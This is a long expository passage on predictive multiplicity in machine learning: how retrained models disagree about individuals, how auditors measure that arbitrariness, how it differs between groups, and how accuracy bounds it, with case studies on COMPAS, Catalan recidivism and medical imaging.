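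Capacity values are hard to interpret, however. The patient above has a capacity of only 1.09 on a scale from 1 to 2, even though the highest score is four times the lowest. Hsu and Calmon concede that capacity can seem small even when the scores differ significantly. For a yes-or-no outcome, the lowest and highest scores will be more useful to a doctor. Capacity is more useful when there are many classes, because no single range can describe how the predictions conflict.

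### When scores vary but decisions do not

A person's decision changes only when their scores fall on both sides of the threshold, so a narrow range that straddles it can produce more reversals than a wide range that lies mostly on one side. Miller and Blume's simulation used a threshold of about 0.53. When a two-layer neural network was trained on new samples of 500 cases, people with a true risk between 0.7 and 0.8 had a 95% range that averaged 39 percentage points wide, but their average flip rate was only 2.3%. With samples of 5,000, people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5 had a range of 15 points and a flip rate of 15.5%.

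Two models can assign the same person different risk scores even when they make the same decision about everyone. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, one classifier assigns a case a risk of 9.3% and another 40%, though their yes-or-no predictions match for all 400 cases. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge this person very different amounts depending on the model, but an audit of approvals alone would show no disagreement between the models.

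The same paper therefore adapts ambiguity and discrepancy to scores by counting people whose predicted risk changes by at least a chosen amount. With a tolerance of 1% in the training loss and a minimum change of 20 percentage points, ambiguity was 35% in a breast-cancer dataset and 96% in a sleep-apnea dataset, while discrepancy was 3.6% and 1.2%, respectively. Nearly every patient in the apnea dataset could have their estimate change by at least 20 points under some model with nearly the same training loss, but switching to any single one of these models changed the estimates of at most about 1.2% of patients by that much.

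When a person's scores are more spread out, their decision often flips more too. In *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, the cases with the widest viable ranges under one noisy training method also had high disagreement. But an auditor can't rely on this, because the relation depends on where people's scores lie relative to the threshold.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* criticises measures that use only the final classes because they discard the models' confidence. The criticism is fair when someone will use the score, but a person who is refused bail experiences only the decision. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting measures based on both scores and classes, which seems the better policy. If two models score a person 0.49 and 0.51, the capacity is almost exactly 1 when calculated from the scores, but 2 when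 calculated from the classes.

### Few models, or a different threshold

Estimates of self-consistency are right on average with any number of models, but a single estimate can be far off if too few are trained. If 90% of all possible models would give someone the same decision, the true self-consistency is 0.82. With 101 models, the estimate will usually fall between 0.73 and 0.90, and there is an 8% chance that it will fall below a cut-off of 0.75. With ten models, that chance is 26%.

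Worst-case measures are too low until the search has found the most extreme models. Adding a model to the set can raise ambiguity, discrepancy, the width of the viable range or Rashomon capacity, but can never lower them. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) says that any estimate from a limited set of near-equal models understates the true conflict. That is true of these four measures but not of the average disagreement between pairs of models, which a small set can overstate as easily as understate.

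Worst-case measures need either many more models or a direct search for extreme ones. The dropout paper generates more models by switching off random parts of a trained neural network, which yields near-equal models 20 to 5,000 times faster than methods such as retraining. Hsu and Calmon search for extremes by adjusting a trained model's weights to push one person's score as far as the tolerance allows. This search found higher capacities than training 100 models from different random starting weights did. They also found that ten models chosen for their differences could show most of the score variation among 163 models on the COMPAS data, which ten models chosen at random might not.

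Moving the threshold changes every measure based on classes, even though the models and their scores stay the same. If the hospital treated patients with a risk of 0.10 or more, all ten models would recommend treatment for the patient above, and self-consistency would rise from 0.47 to 1. At a threshold of 0.40, eight models would advise against treatment and two would recommend it, so self-consistency would be 0.64. At either threshold, the scores would still range from 0.12 to 0.50.

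A developer could exploit this, for example by setting the threshold to zero. Every model would then classify everyone as positive, so the system would be perfectly consistent but useless. An auditor should therefore calculate self-consistency at the threshold the institution uses, and recalculate it if the institution changes that threshold.

| Measure | Question | With few models | If the threshold moves |
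|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, or one minus the flip rate | How often do two runs agree about this person? | Right on average but imprecise | Changes |
| Classification instability index | How often would retraining reverse the original decision? | Right on average but imprecise | Changes |
| Ambiguity (of classes) | How many people would at least one near-equal model reclassify? | Too low | Changes |
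| Discrepancy (of classes) | How many people could a switch to one near-equal model reclassify? | Too low | Changes |
| 95% prediction range | Between what limits does this person's score usually fall? | Imprecise and usually too narrow | Stays the same |
| Mean absolute difference | How far does retraining move the score on average? | Right on average but imprecise | Stays the same |
| Viable prediction range | How low or high could a near-equal model score this person? | Too narrow | Stays the same |
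| Rashomon capacity (of scores) | How strongly do near-equal models conflict across all the classes? | Too low | Stays the same |

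## Comparing arbitrariness between groups

Once every person in a test set has a self-consistency value, an auditor can check whether one group's values are lower than another's. Cooper and colleagues compare whole distributions because an average doesn't show how instability is spread within a group. A group can average 0.85 because everyone's predictions are slightly unstable, or because 30% of its members get predictions that are effectively coin flips while the rest get the same answer every time.

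For each group they plot a cumulative curve. Its height at any level κ, written F(κ), is the share of the group whose self-consistency is κ or lower, so the curve rises early for a group with many unstable predictions. The *Wasserstein-1 distance* is the area between the two groups' curves:

W₁ = ∫ |F₀(κ) − F₁(κ)| dκ

Suppose the four people in group A have self-consistencies of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the four in group B have 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. From 0.5 until just below 1, A's curve is at a height of 0.25 and B's is at 0.5. The gap is 0.25 high and 0.5 wide, so the distance is 0.125. This is also how much B's values would have to change, on average, to match A's. One of the four values would have to rise by 0.5, which averages to 0.125 per person.

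### A distance without a direction

Swapping A and B also gives 0.125, because the formula ignores the sign of the gap. An auditor who reports only the distance shows that the groups differ, but not which one gets less consistent predictions.

The distance can also be positive when the averages are equal. Suppose everyone in group C has a self-consistency of 0.75, while half of group D has 0.5 and the other half has 1. Both groups average 0.75, but their curves are 0.5 apart between 0.5 and 1, so the distance is 0.25, twice that of the first example. Which group is worse off depends on how much inconsistency the institution will accept. A rule against acting on predictions with self-consistency below 0.8 would exclude everyone in C but only half of D. If the concern is predictions that amount to coin flips, D is worse off, because half its members receive them and no one in C does.

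When one group's curve is never below the other's, as with B and A, the distance equals the difference between the groups' averages, and the group with the higher curve does no better at any cut-off. An auditor can't tell from the distance alone whether this is the case, so it makes sense to also report each group's average and the share of each group below the cut-off the institution uses.

### Severe but not systematic

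Cooper and colleagues ran this test on COMPAS, German and Taiwanese credit data, the older income benchmark Old Adult, three tasks built from newer Californian census data, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas. They mainly used logistic regression, decision trees and random forests, usually with 101 resamples and ten train-test splits (five for the newer census tasks).

With random forests, the distance was 0.127 between men and women in Old Adult and 0.007 between white and non-white people in COMPAS. But the COMPAS predictions were much more arbitrary overall. About a quarter were close to coin flips, and 54% of each racial group had a self-consistency below 0.75, compared with 28% of men and 11% of women in Old Adult. Arbitrariness can therefore be severe without being systematic, so a small distance is not evidence that the predictions are reliable.

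These published figures are on a different scale from the 0.125 in the worked example. With 101 models, self-consistency can take only 51 values, and the study averages the gap between the curves over those values instead of measuring the area between them. On that scale, the worked example's figure would be about 0.245. Neighbouring values differ by one dissenting model, so multiplying a published figure by 51 converts it to a number of models. For Old Adult, an average of about 6.5 of the 101 models would have to change sides on each woman's case for the women's distribution to match the men's. For COMPAS, the equivalent number is less than half a model.

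The table gives some of the study's distances on this scale. The last column shows how many people in each group had a self-consistency below 0.75 with decision trees.

| Dataset and grouping | Cases | Logistic regression | Decision trees | Random forests | Below 0.75 (trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Adult, sex | 30,162 | 0.021 | 0.139 | 0.127 | Men 38%, women 18% |
| COMPAS, race | 6,167 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.007 | Non-white 62%, white 64% |
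| South German Credit, sex | 690 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.018 | Men 65%, women 65% |
| Taiwan Credit, sex | 30,000 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.024 | Men 60%, women 57% |
| Texas mortgages, ethnicity | 576,978 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.038 | Hispanic or Latino 40%, others 33% |
| Texas mortgages, race | 576,978 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Non-white 35%, white 35% |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that systematic arbitrariness is rare and that only Old Adult has a large amount of it. The distance between groups is 0.139 in Old Adult and 0.051 in the Texas mortgage data. But even in the Texas data, 40% of Hispanic or Latino applicants had a self-consistency below 0.75, compared with 33% of other applicants. The dataset is so large that chance can hardly explain this difference, so a regulator might reasonably call it systematic.

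Changing the type of model can shrink the distance without making the groups more equal in relative terms. With logistic regression, only 4.4% of men and 1.8% of women in Old Adult were below 0.75, so the distance fell to 0.021. Men were still more than twice as likely as women to be below 0.75.

The difference in Old Adult probably arises because a smaller share of women than men earned $50,000 or more, which is what the models had to predict. The study's figures imply that about 11% of the women and 32% of the men did. Most women's scores are therefore likely to be far below the threshold, where a different training sample seldom changes the classification. An auditor would have noticed a disparity from ordinary error rates in this case, since the random forests misclassified 21% of men and 9% of women. Error rates are not a dependable guide to differences in arbitrariness, though. When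 decision trees predicted employment in the newer census data, they misclassified 25% of women and 20% of men, but the distance between the sexes in arbitrariness was only 0.001.

### Does averaging remove unfairness?

Cooper and colleagues also claim, more controversially, that most benchmarks are close to fair once variance is taken into account, even without methods to make them fairer. They define fairness as similar error rates between groups. In their view, many reports of unfairness come from researchers who trained only a few models and happened to get unequal error rates.

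There is strong evidence that a single model can mislead researchers about which group has the higher error rate. Among 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS, one misclassified 40.5% of non-white people and 31.5% of white people, while another misclassified 35.2% of non-white people and 42.2% of white people. Although their overall error rates were almost identical, at 37.4% and 37.6%, a researcher who trained only the first would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who trained only the second. The two forests had different test sets, which probably accounts for part of the reversal. Averaged over all the forests, the gap in error between the groups was only one percentage point.

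The claim that the benchmarks are nearly fair is harder to accept. On COMPAS, the study reports that logistic regression's false positive rates differed by 2.1 points between the racial groups and its false negative rates by 2.4. In these results, however, a group's two rates add up to its total error, so they must be shares of the whole group. A false positive rate normally means the share of people *who did not reoffend* whom the model wrongly flagged, which is also how the study defines it. By that definition, the published figures imply that the models flagged about 29% of non-white people and 21% of white people who did not reoffend, and missed about 37% of non-white reoffenders and 53% of white ones. Many people would not call these gaps of about 8 and 16 points close to fair. Cooper and colleagues remark that their small gaps do not fit with much of the earlier literature, and the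 difference in denominators probably explains part of the mismatch.

The choice of denominator can reverse the direction of a gap. For random forests on Old Adult, the study reports a false negative rate of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women, calculated over everyone in each group. Among only those who earned $50,000 or more, the forests missed about 37% of the men and 46% of the women.

A second difficulty is that the results for the combined models leave out people for whom self-consistency is below 0.75, because the method makes no prediction for them. With random forests on COMPAS, that excluded more than half of the test set. The excluded cases are also harder to predict. In Old Adult, the error was close to 40% among them and 8% among the rest. Someone still has to decide those cases, so a small gap among the easier ones does not show that the whole process treats the groups alike. By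 the study's own measure, the gaps for random forests on COMPAS grew, from 2.0 to 3.2 points in false positives and from 0.9 to 3.7 points in false negatives.

Abstention doesn't explain everything, because the average gap in total error on COMPAS was already small before the method left anyone out. But averaging can only remove the part of a gap that varies from model to model. When logistic regression predicted employment, self-consistency was practically the same for both groups, yet the models misclassified 25.8% of women and 20.8% of men. Combining 101 of these models still left a gap of 4.9 percentage points. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this task and Old Adult as exceptions. Old Adult is one of the field's three standard benchmarks, along with COMPAS and South German Credit.

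An average over models may also fail to describe the model that affects people. If half of a lender's possible models would disadvantage women and half would disadvantage men, the learning process produces no disadvantage to either group on average, but the lender will deploy only one of those models. Cooper and colleagues themselves note that no individual model need have the average gap. Their results are a good reason to distrust fairness findings from a few training runs, whether reassuring or alarming, but much weaker evidence that the underlying unfairness is small.

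### Fairness scores that depend on the seed

Like resampling, the random choices made during training can change these gaps. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) kept the data and the train-test split fixed and changed only those choices. They trained small neural networks to predict income, employment, and whether a person in a photograph was smiling. They measured the gap between men and women as the average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates. This gap varied far more from run to run than overall performance did.

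To find the cause, they varied the starting weights and the order of the training cases separately. They trained 50 networks with different starting weights but the same order, and followed the gap from the 100th pass through the data to the 300th. In the income task, the gap rose and fell almost together across the networks, with an average correlation of 0.94. Among another 50 networks with the same starting weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. The other two tasks gave similar results.

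The gap between groups depends most on the cases a network saw last in training. When Ganesh and colleagues trained networks with different histories further on the same short sequence of cases, their gaps converged well before a full pass through the data. By choosing the order of a single final pass, the researchers could make the gap much smaller or much larger with little effect on overall performance. A developer could do the same before an audit without changing the training records. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer chose the final model, and retrain with other orders instead of relying on one fairness score.

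Because the gap changes so much from pass to pass, the networks saved during one long run can be used in place of networks from many separate runs. The spread of gaps over 200 passes of a single run closely matched the spread over 200 runs, and Ganesh and colleagues estimate that this shortcut could reduce computing by a factor of 50. It applies to variation from the seed in networks like these. Ganesh and colleagues tested it on group scores, so an auditor who wants to know how often a particular person's decision would flip should still retrain.

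The study also found that predictions changed most often for high-income women, the rarest group in the income data. The share of them whose prediction changed at least once during the later passes was almost twice that of any other group. In Old Adult, men's predictions were less consistent than women's. The datasets differ, but both patterns could occur in the same one. If most women have low incomes and stable predictions, women as a whole will look consistent even when the predictions for high-income women are very unstable. Where the true outcomes are known, an auditor should therefore compare groups' self-consistency within each outcome as well as overall. In lending, this would show whether predictions are unstable for women who would repay, the women who lose most from an arbitrary refusal.

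### When a fairness correction adds arbitrariness

A developer who finds a gap in error rates may apply a correction, such as retraining the model under a constraint or adjusting its outputs for each group. Cooper and colleagues suspected that this might bring variance back, but left the question open. Long, Hsu and colleagues (*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, 2023) tested it by training ten models of each type with different seeds, applying several standard corrections, and measuring how much each person's score varied across the ten models before and after.

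In a dataset of US high-school students, random forests mostly agreed about each student before the correction. Afterwards, their predictions were consistent across seeds for about half of the students but comparable to a coin flip for 20%. In Brazilian exam data, the corrections gave excellent results by the usual standards, cutting the gap between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04 (on a measure similar to the one above) while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But two of them made scores vary much more for the less consistent half of the students and less for the other half.

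A fairness constraint can increase disagreement between models even though it rules some out. Long and colleagues explain this with a classifier that predicts yes when a single number is above a cut-off. Without a constraint, a cut-off of 0 makes fewer mistakes than any other. But at 0 the gap between the groups is 0.15, and the constraint allows at most 0.1. The developer can meet it by moving the cut-off down or up. The best permitted cut-off on each side makes the same number of mistakes, so there are now two best models instead of one. The two models disagree about anyone whose number lies between the cut-offs, and neither accuracy nor fairness gives a reason to choose between them.

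Equal accuracy between groups does not limit such conflicts. Long and colleagues prove that, if any type of model is allowed, a set of models can be equally accurate in every group and still give conflicting predictions to as many people as their error rate allows. In Marx and colleagues' example, four classifiers are each wrong about a different quarter of the cases. If each quarter included a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women, the classifiers would be equally accurate for both sexes and still conflict about everyone. This is a constructed worst case, and real corrections may produce far fewer conflicts.

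The extra arbitrariness also depends on the method. One correction, called Leveraging, produced models that agreed on 90% of the Brazilian students. In the high-school data, strict and lenient versions of another correction had similar variation, and both differed clearly from the uncorrected models. So a different correction might avoid the problem even where a milder version of the same one may not. These experiments used only ten models per correction and measured variation between individuals, so they do not show that the added arbitrariness falls on the group the correction was meant to help. A developer can check this by comparing self-consistency curves again after applying the correction.

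### Small groups and chance differences

The distance between two groups cannot be negative, so when the true distance is zero, sampling error can only increase the measured one. Suppose that in each of two large populations, a quarter of people have a self-consistency of 0.5 and the rest have 1, so the true distance is zero. If an auditor draws 50 people from each, the measured distance (the area between the curves) will average about 0.035, because one sample will usually contain more people with the lower self-consistency than the other. With 5,000 from each, it will average about 0.0035.

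South German Credit shows the effect. Its distances of 0.016 to 0.018 are larger than those for race in the Texas mortgage data, but the dataset has only 690 people, few of them women. Cooper and colleagues divided it into training and test data 1,000 times and trained 1,001 random forests on each division. Average self-consistency was nearly equal, at 0.766 for women and 0.769 for men, but the women's average had a standard deviation of 0.04 across divisions, compared with 0.016 for the men's. An auditor with a single test set could easily have found a difference of several points in either direction. The distance of 0.024 in Taiwan Credit is only slightly larger, but it comes from 30,000 people and is much more likely to be real.

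Even in a large dataset, arbitrariness is hard to measure precisely for small groups. The Catalan prison data in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* cover 17,542 releases over ten years, of which only 655 were of women. The test set consists of the releases from 2019, which would include about 65 women and 1,700 men if releases were spread evenly over the years. If the true rate of disagreement between models were 30% for both sexes, the measured rate would usually fall between 28% and 32% for men, but could easily fall anywhere from 19% to 41% for women. The study also combines age, sex and nationality to define eight groups, some of them smaller still. Its search for fairer models minimizes the largest gap in error rates between any two groups. This is a sensible goal, but the largest gap tends to grow by chance as the number of small groups increases.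 An auditor who looks for the largest gap in self-consistency will face the same problem.

A *permutation test* shows whether chance could explain a difference. The auditor keeps everyone's self-consistency value but shuffles the group labels, so that each group has its original size but random members. The auditor then recalculates the distance. After several thousand shuffles, the auditor counts how many produced a distance at least as large as the real one. The test requires no further model training, so it takes very little computation.

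The two groups of four from the start of this section together contain three people at 0.5 and five at 1, and there are 70 ways to divide these eight people into two groups of four. In 60 of these, one group gets two of the people at 0.5 and the other gets one, for a distance of 0.125. In the other ten, one group gets all three and the distance is 0.375. Every division therefore gives at least the real distance of 0.125, so the example contains no evidence of a difference between the groups. With 40 people in each group and the same proportions, only about 4% of shuffles would match or exceed the real distance.

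To estimate how large a difference is, an auditor can draw people with replacement from each group, recalculate the difference between the groups' averages, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. This method works better for the difference in averages, or in the shares below a cut-off, than for the distance. Those differences can be positive or negative, so their interval can include zero when the groups are alike, which an interval for the distance almost never does.

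Both methods treat the trained models and the original dataset as fixed. Repeating the analysis on several train-test splits shows whether the result depends on one split, but all the splits reuse the same records, so a new dataset could give a different answer even if the splits agree. Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. Cooper and colleagues report 48 distances between groups for individual models. If none of the groups really differed, a test with a 5% error rate would still flag two or three of these distances on average.

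Very large datasets have the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference can pass a permutation test. For the decision trees, the distance between racial groups in Texas was 0.001, which corresponds to about a twentieth of one model out of 101. Even if a permutation test showed that this difference was not due to chance, it would be too small to matter to an applicant.

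## How far accuracy limits disagreement

When two models give the same person opposite yes-or-no classifications, one of them must be wrong. Models that are rarely wrong can therefore rarely disagree, so accuracy limits arbitrariness, but only loosely. At 80% accuracy, two models from the same learning process might agree about everyone or disagree about nearly a third of people.

### From error to disagreement

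Suppose the auditor knows the true outcomes. Let r be the share of all the models a learning process could produce that misclassify a particular person. Two models picked at random disagree about this person when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability that the first is wrong and the second is right is r(1 − r), and the reverse is equally likely, so the person's flip rate is 2r(1 − r). The flip rate is 0.18 whether 10% or 90% of the models misclassify the person, so it can't show whether the majority is right.

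Averaging over people brings in accuracy. The average of r is the models' average error rate, e. The average of r² is e² plus the variance of r, written Var(r), which measures how unevenly the errors fall on different people. This gives

average disagreement = 2[e(1 − e) − Var(r)].

Accuracy fixes the error rate e, which limits disagreement to at most 2e(1 − e). This limit is 44% for logistic regression on COMPAS, which is 67% accurate. It falls to 32% at 80% accuracy, 18% at 90% and 2% at 99%. Disagreement can be lower than the limit by an amount that depends on Var(r), which accuracy does not determine.

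Research on voting among classifiers uses an equivalent form. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) credits Lacasse and colleagues with splitting the average error into half the disagreement plus the *joint error*, the probability that two random models are both wrong about a random person. For a given average error, models therefore disagree less when they make the same mistakes more often.

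### Three learning processes with 80% accuracy

The table compares three invented learning processes. Each produces models that are right about 80% of people.

| Process | What the models do | Var(r) | Average disagreement | People with any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed errors | All of them misclassify the same 20% of people | 0.16 | 0 | None |
| Coin flips | Each guesses at random for the same 40% of people and is right about the rest | 0.06 | 0.20 | 40% |
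| Spread errors | A different 20% of them misclassify each person | 0 | 0.32 | Everyone |

It is easy to build a model that makes the same errors every time it is retrained. Of the people released from Catalan prisons in 2019, 29% reoffended. A model that predicted that nobody would reoffend would therefore be 71% accurate, and retraining would never change its predictions.

Spread errors are harder to produce because they require outcomes that the features can predict. If two people have identical records but only one reoffends, every model classifies them alike and is wrong about exactly one of them. If 20% of the models misclassify the first person, the other 80% misclassify the second. Such noise makes r uneven unless the models split evenly, so disagreement in a noisy task like predicting crime will usually stay below the ceiling.

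The same arithmetic applies within each group. If a lender's models are 80% accurate for both men and women, but always misclassify the same men while spreading their errors evenly across all the women, the average flip rate is 0 for men and 0.32 for women. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't rule out systematic arbitrariness. When accuracy differs between groups, it only sets a different maximum average flip rate for each. For example, the random forests that misclassified 21% of men and 9% of women in Old Adult could have had average flip rates of up to 0.33 for men and 0.16 for women.

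### When disagreement equals error

In the coin-flip process, the models disagree on 20% of people and get 20% wrong. If the two rates always matched, we could measure a system's average arbitrariness by its error rate, without retraining models.

Some neural networks disagree with each other about as often as they make errors. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. Each network was trained on 10,000 images. When the two networks had different training data and different starting weights, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%. When only the starting weights differed, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%. Nakkiran and Bansal had already reported the pattern in 2020 for networks with separate training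 sets. Jiang and colleagues call it the *generalization disagreement equality*, and were surprised that it nearly held even when both networks had learned from the same images.

They prove that the models' average disagreement equals their average error if their votes are calibrated, meaning that among the people whom a share q of the models classify as positive, a share q are actually positive. This is a condition on the votes of many models, not on the scores of one. For two classes, the proof is short. Within such a group, two random models disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A share q of the group are actually positive, and a share 1 − q of the models misclassify each of them. The remaining 1 − q are actually negative, and a share q of the models misclassify each of them. The average error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).

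For example, suppose that for each of 100 people, 90% of the models predict that the person will repay a loan, and 90 of the people do. Everyone's flip rate is 0.18. The error rate is 0.1 for each person who repays and 0.9 for each who defaults, which also averages 0.18. The two rates match on average but differ for every person. Jiang and colleagues report the same pattern in real data, where many cases have more error than disagreement, many have the reverse, and the differences cancel out. So even where the equality holds, it applies to the average and not necessarily to any one applicant.

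With fixed errors, the models are unanimous even about people they misclassify, so the votes are overconfident and disagreement (0) is below the error rate (0.20). With spread errors, the majority is always right but has only 80% of the votes, so the votes are underconfident and disagreement (0.32) is above the error rate.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that using the argument to estimate error without labels is circular, because checking that the votes are calibrated on new cases requires the true labels, and a developer who has those can simply calculate the error. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and on a related collection with images from another source. Calibration was worse on the second collection, and on both it got worse as they included cases with more disagreement.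 But the gap between error and disagreement levelled off rather than growing with the calibration error. The equality may therefore be more robust than the theory suggests, for reasons that nobody has fully explained.

A more basic problem in predicting what people will do is that models can agree even when the outcome is uncertain. If they all correctly estimate a 70% risk of reoffending, they will all make the same prediction, so their votes will be far from calibrated even though their scores are well calibrated. In an extreme case from Miller and Blume's simulation, logistic regression with a deterministic solver was wrong about roughly a quarter of patients, yet changing the seed never changed a prediction. An auditor of a recidivism or lending model should measure disagreement directly rather than infer it from the error rate.

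### A guarantee for a set of models

The ceiling of 2e(1 − e) assumes that the auditor draws from a very large number of models. With fewer models, disagreement can be higher. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) proves that models with the same error rate e disagree on average about at most a share 2e of people, which is 40% at 80% accuracy. Five models reach this limit if each misclassifies a different fifth of the people. A sixth model with the same accuracy would have to repeat some of the others' mistakes.

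*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, by Singh and Castillo, gives the exact limit for any number of models K. Let μ be the average number of models that misclassify a person, which is K times the average error rate, and let δ be the fractional part of μ. Then

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

The proof starts from the same count as before. If r of the K models misclassify a person, where r is now a number of models rather than a share, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given total number of errors, the number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. The term with δ corrects for the fact that r must be a whole number.

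If ten models have an average error of 25%, μ is 2.5. In the most even arrangement, two models misclassify half of the people and three misclassify the other half. That gives 16 disagreeing pairs for each person in the first half and 21 for each in the second, an average of 18.5 out of 45. Self-consistency must therefore average at least 0.59. The bound is tight, meaning that some set of models and cases reaches it exactly, as the four classifiers in Marx and colleagues' constructed example do.

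A developer can calculate this guarantee before training most of the models. If the highest error allowed in a near-equal set is below one half, the developer can put it into the formula to get a minimum level of agreement for any K models from the set. The guarantee applies to the data the developer used to measure the error, so it may not hold on new cases.

### Prison releases in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo built alternatives to RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, and compared the results with the guarantee. Their models predict whether a person will return to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime. They tested the models on the 1,881 releases from 2019, out of 17,542 in the data.

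The 78 near-equal models agreed 91% of the time on average, far more than the bound guarantees. The search for them started from models that were about 65% accurate on the test set. If the 78 were about as accurate, the bound guaranteed only about 54% agreement, and their 9% disagreement was about a fifth of the maximum. On the same assumption, when one model was wrong about a person, there was about an 87% chance that a second was wrong too. These models are thus much closer to the fixed-error process than to the other two.

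The models agreed even though they gave substantially different weights to many features, so two models could reach the same prediction by different scoring rules. Singh and Castillo found that disagreement was concentrated among people whose average scores were close to the decision threshold, while models almost always agreed about people far from it. A simple rule can therefore settle the disputed cases, such as the study's proposal to give each person the lowest risk score from any of the models.

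Even when all the models agree, they can be wrong. If the 78 models were right about half the time in the roughly 30% of cases where they disagreed, then all of them were wrong about roughly a fifth of the people in the test set. Using a different model from the set would not help those people.

On COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues and Marx and colleagues both found much more arbitrariness than Singh and Castillo did. Singh and Castillo attribute the difference to their own models making largely the same errors, perhaps because every model had to meet extra conditions on error rates and rehabilitation. The earlier studies imposed no such conditions.

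The methods also differ in ways that could account for much of the gap. Cooper and colleagues trained each model on a new resample, whereas all 78 Catalan models learned from the same records, so the Catalan figure omits the variation that different data would cause. For each person, Marx and colleagues searched for a model that would reverse the prediction. Singh and Castillo compared only the models their search kept, and left the search for individual reversals to future work. Their result is good evidence that many models of nearly equal accuracy can produce few conflicting predictions, but it does not show that recidivism prediction is less arbitrary in Catalonia than in the United States.

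### Medical images

In the largest of these comparisons, Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network type, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The other layers started from the same weights, already trained on ordinary photographs.

A case counts as unstable if the 50 models do not all make the same prediction for it. The share of unstable cases ranged from 1.2% for one network type on blood-cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. A case is unstable even if only one model differs from the rest, so this share can be much higher than the rate at which two models disagree. Two random models from the breast-ultrasound set disagreed about only 10.6% of the images. That rate would result if about six of the 50 models differed from the rest on each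 unstable image.

The next table shows average error and disagreement for the network type with the 50% figure.

| Images | Average error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Abdominal CT | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Breast ultrasound | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| Retinal scans | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Chest X-rays | about 17% | 2.7% |

The models had almost the same error rate on ultrasound images as on retinal scans, but they disagreed more than twice as often on ultrasound. The amount of training data may be part of the reason, since the models learned from 97,477 retinal scans and only 546 ultrasound images. The number of classes does not explain the difference, because the retinal task has four classes and the ultrasound task has two. Extra classes allow more disagreement, since two models can then both be wrong and still give different answers.

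The models made the most errors on the X-ray task, which involved detecting certain conditions, but they disagreed about fewer than 3% of cases. If one model was wrong, a second would also have been wrong more than 90% of the time. Lockfisch and colleagues attribute such errors to biases that all the models share. They cite the generalization disagreement equality to explain why error and disagreement rise together, but their X-ray results are far from satisfying it. One reason may be that they varied much less between models than Jiang and colleagues, who gave the whole network new starting weights. A hospital that relied on disagreement between these models to flag doubtful X-rays would miss most of the mistakes.

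### Can a more accurate model be more arbitrary?

Better accuracy lowers the ceiling on disagreement, but Black and colleagues argue that it can also increase the disagreement that actually occurs. A more flexible type of model may make fewer errors because it fits the real pattern better, while depending more on the particular training sample or seed. If a developer replaced the fixed-error process with one in which 10% of the models misclassified each person, the error rate would fall from 20% to 10%, but disagreement would rise from 0 to 18%.

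Lockfisch and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of the same network, one with 5.3 million adjustable parameters and one with 19.5 million. On the retinal and ultrasound images, the larger version was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of cases on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three kinds of image, accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points and the share of unanimous cases by at most 0.6. They conclude that extra capacity improves stability when it improves accuracy, contrary to what Black and colleagues would predict.

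Black and colleagues and Lockfisch and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Black and colleagues say that disagreement *can* rise with accuracy, and they mainly contrast simple models with complex ones. Lockfisch and colleagues compared two networks that were both very large. Miller and Blume's comparison is closer to the one Black and colleagues have in mind, and it found neural networks less consistent than logistic regression at similar accuracy. A developer who moves from a scoring rule to a neural network should therefore measure disagreement again, even if accuracy improves.

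Individual cases can also change while the total stays the same. Switching to the larger network barely changed the share of unanimous X-ray cases, but about 5% of cases either became unanimous or stopped being so. Some patients went from a stable, correct prediction to an unstable one.

Black and colleagues prove that if everyone's real probability is more than c away from one half, average disagreement is at most (e − R)/c, where e is the models' error and R is the lowest error any model could achieve. Disagreement must therefore disappear as e approaches R. Suppose everyone's probability of reoffending is below 30% or above 70%, so that c is 0.2, and the models' error is one percentage point above the minimum. Then they disagree about at most 5% of people, however large the minimum is, because the bound depends on the avoidable part of the error, e − R. But developers rarely know R, and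 the bound gives no useful limit if some people's probabilities are very close to one half, where models are most likely to disagree.

### Is variation harmless if the average stays the same?

Some researchers see little reason to worry about differences between training runs. The best evidence for this view comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023; first circulated as *Calibrated Chaos*). Jordan trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.4%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

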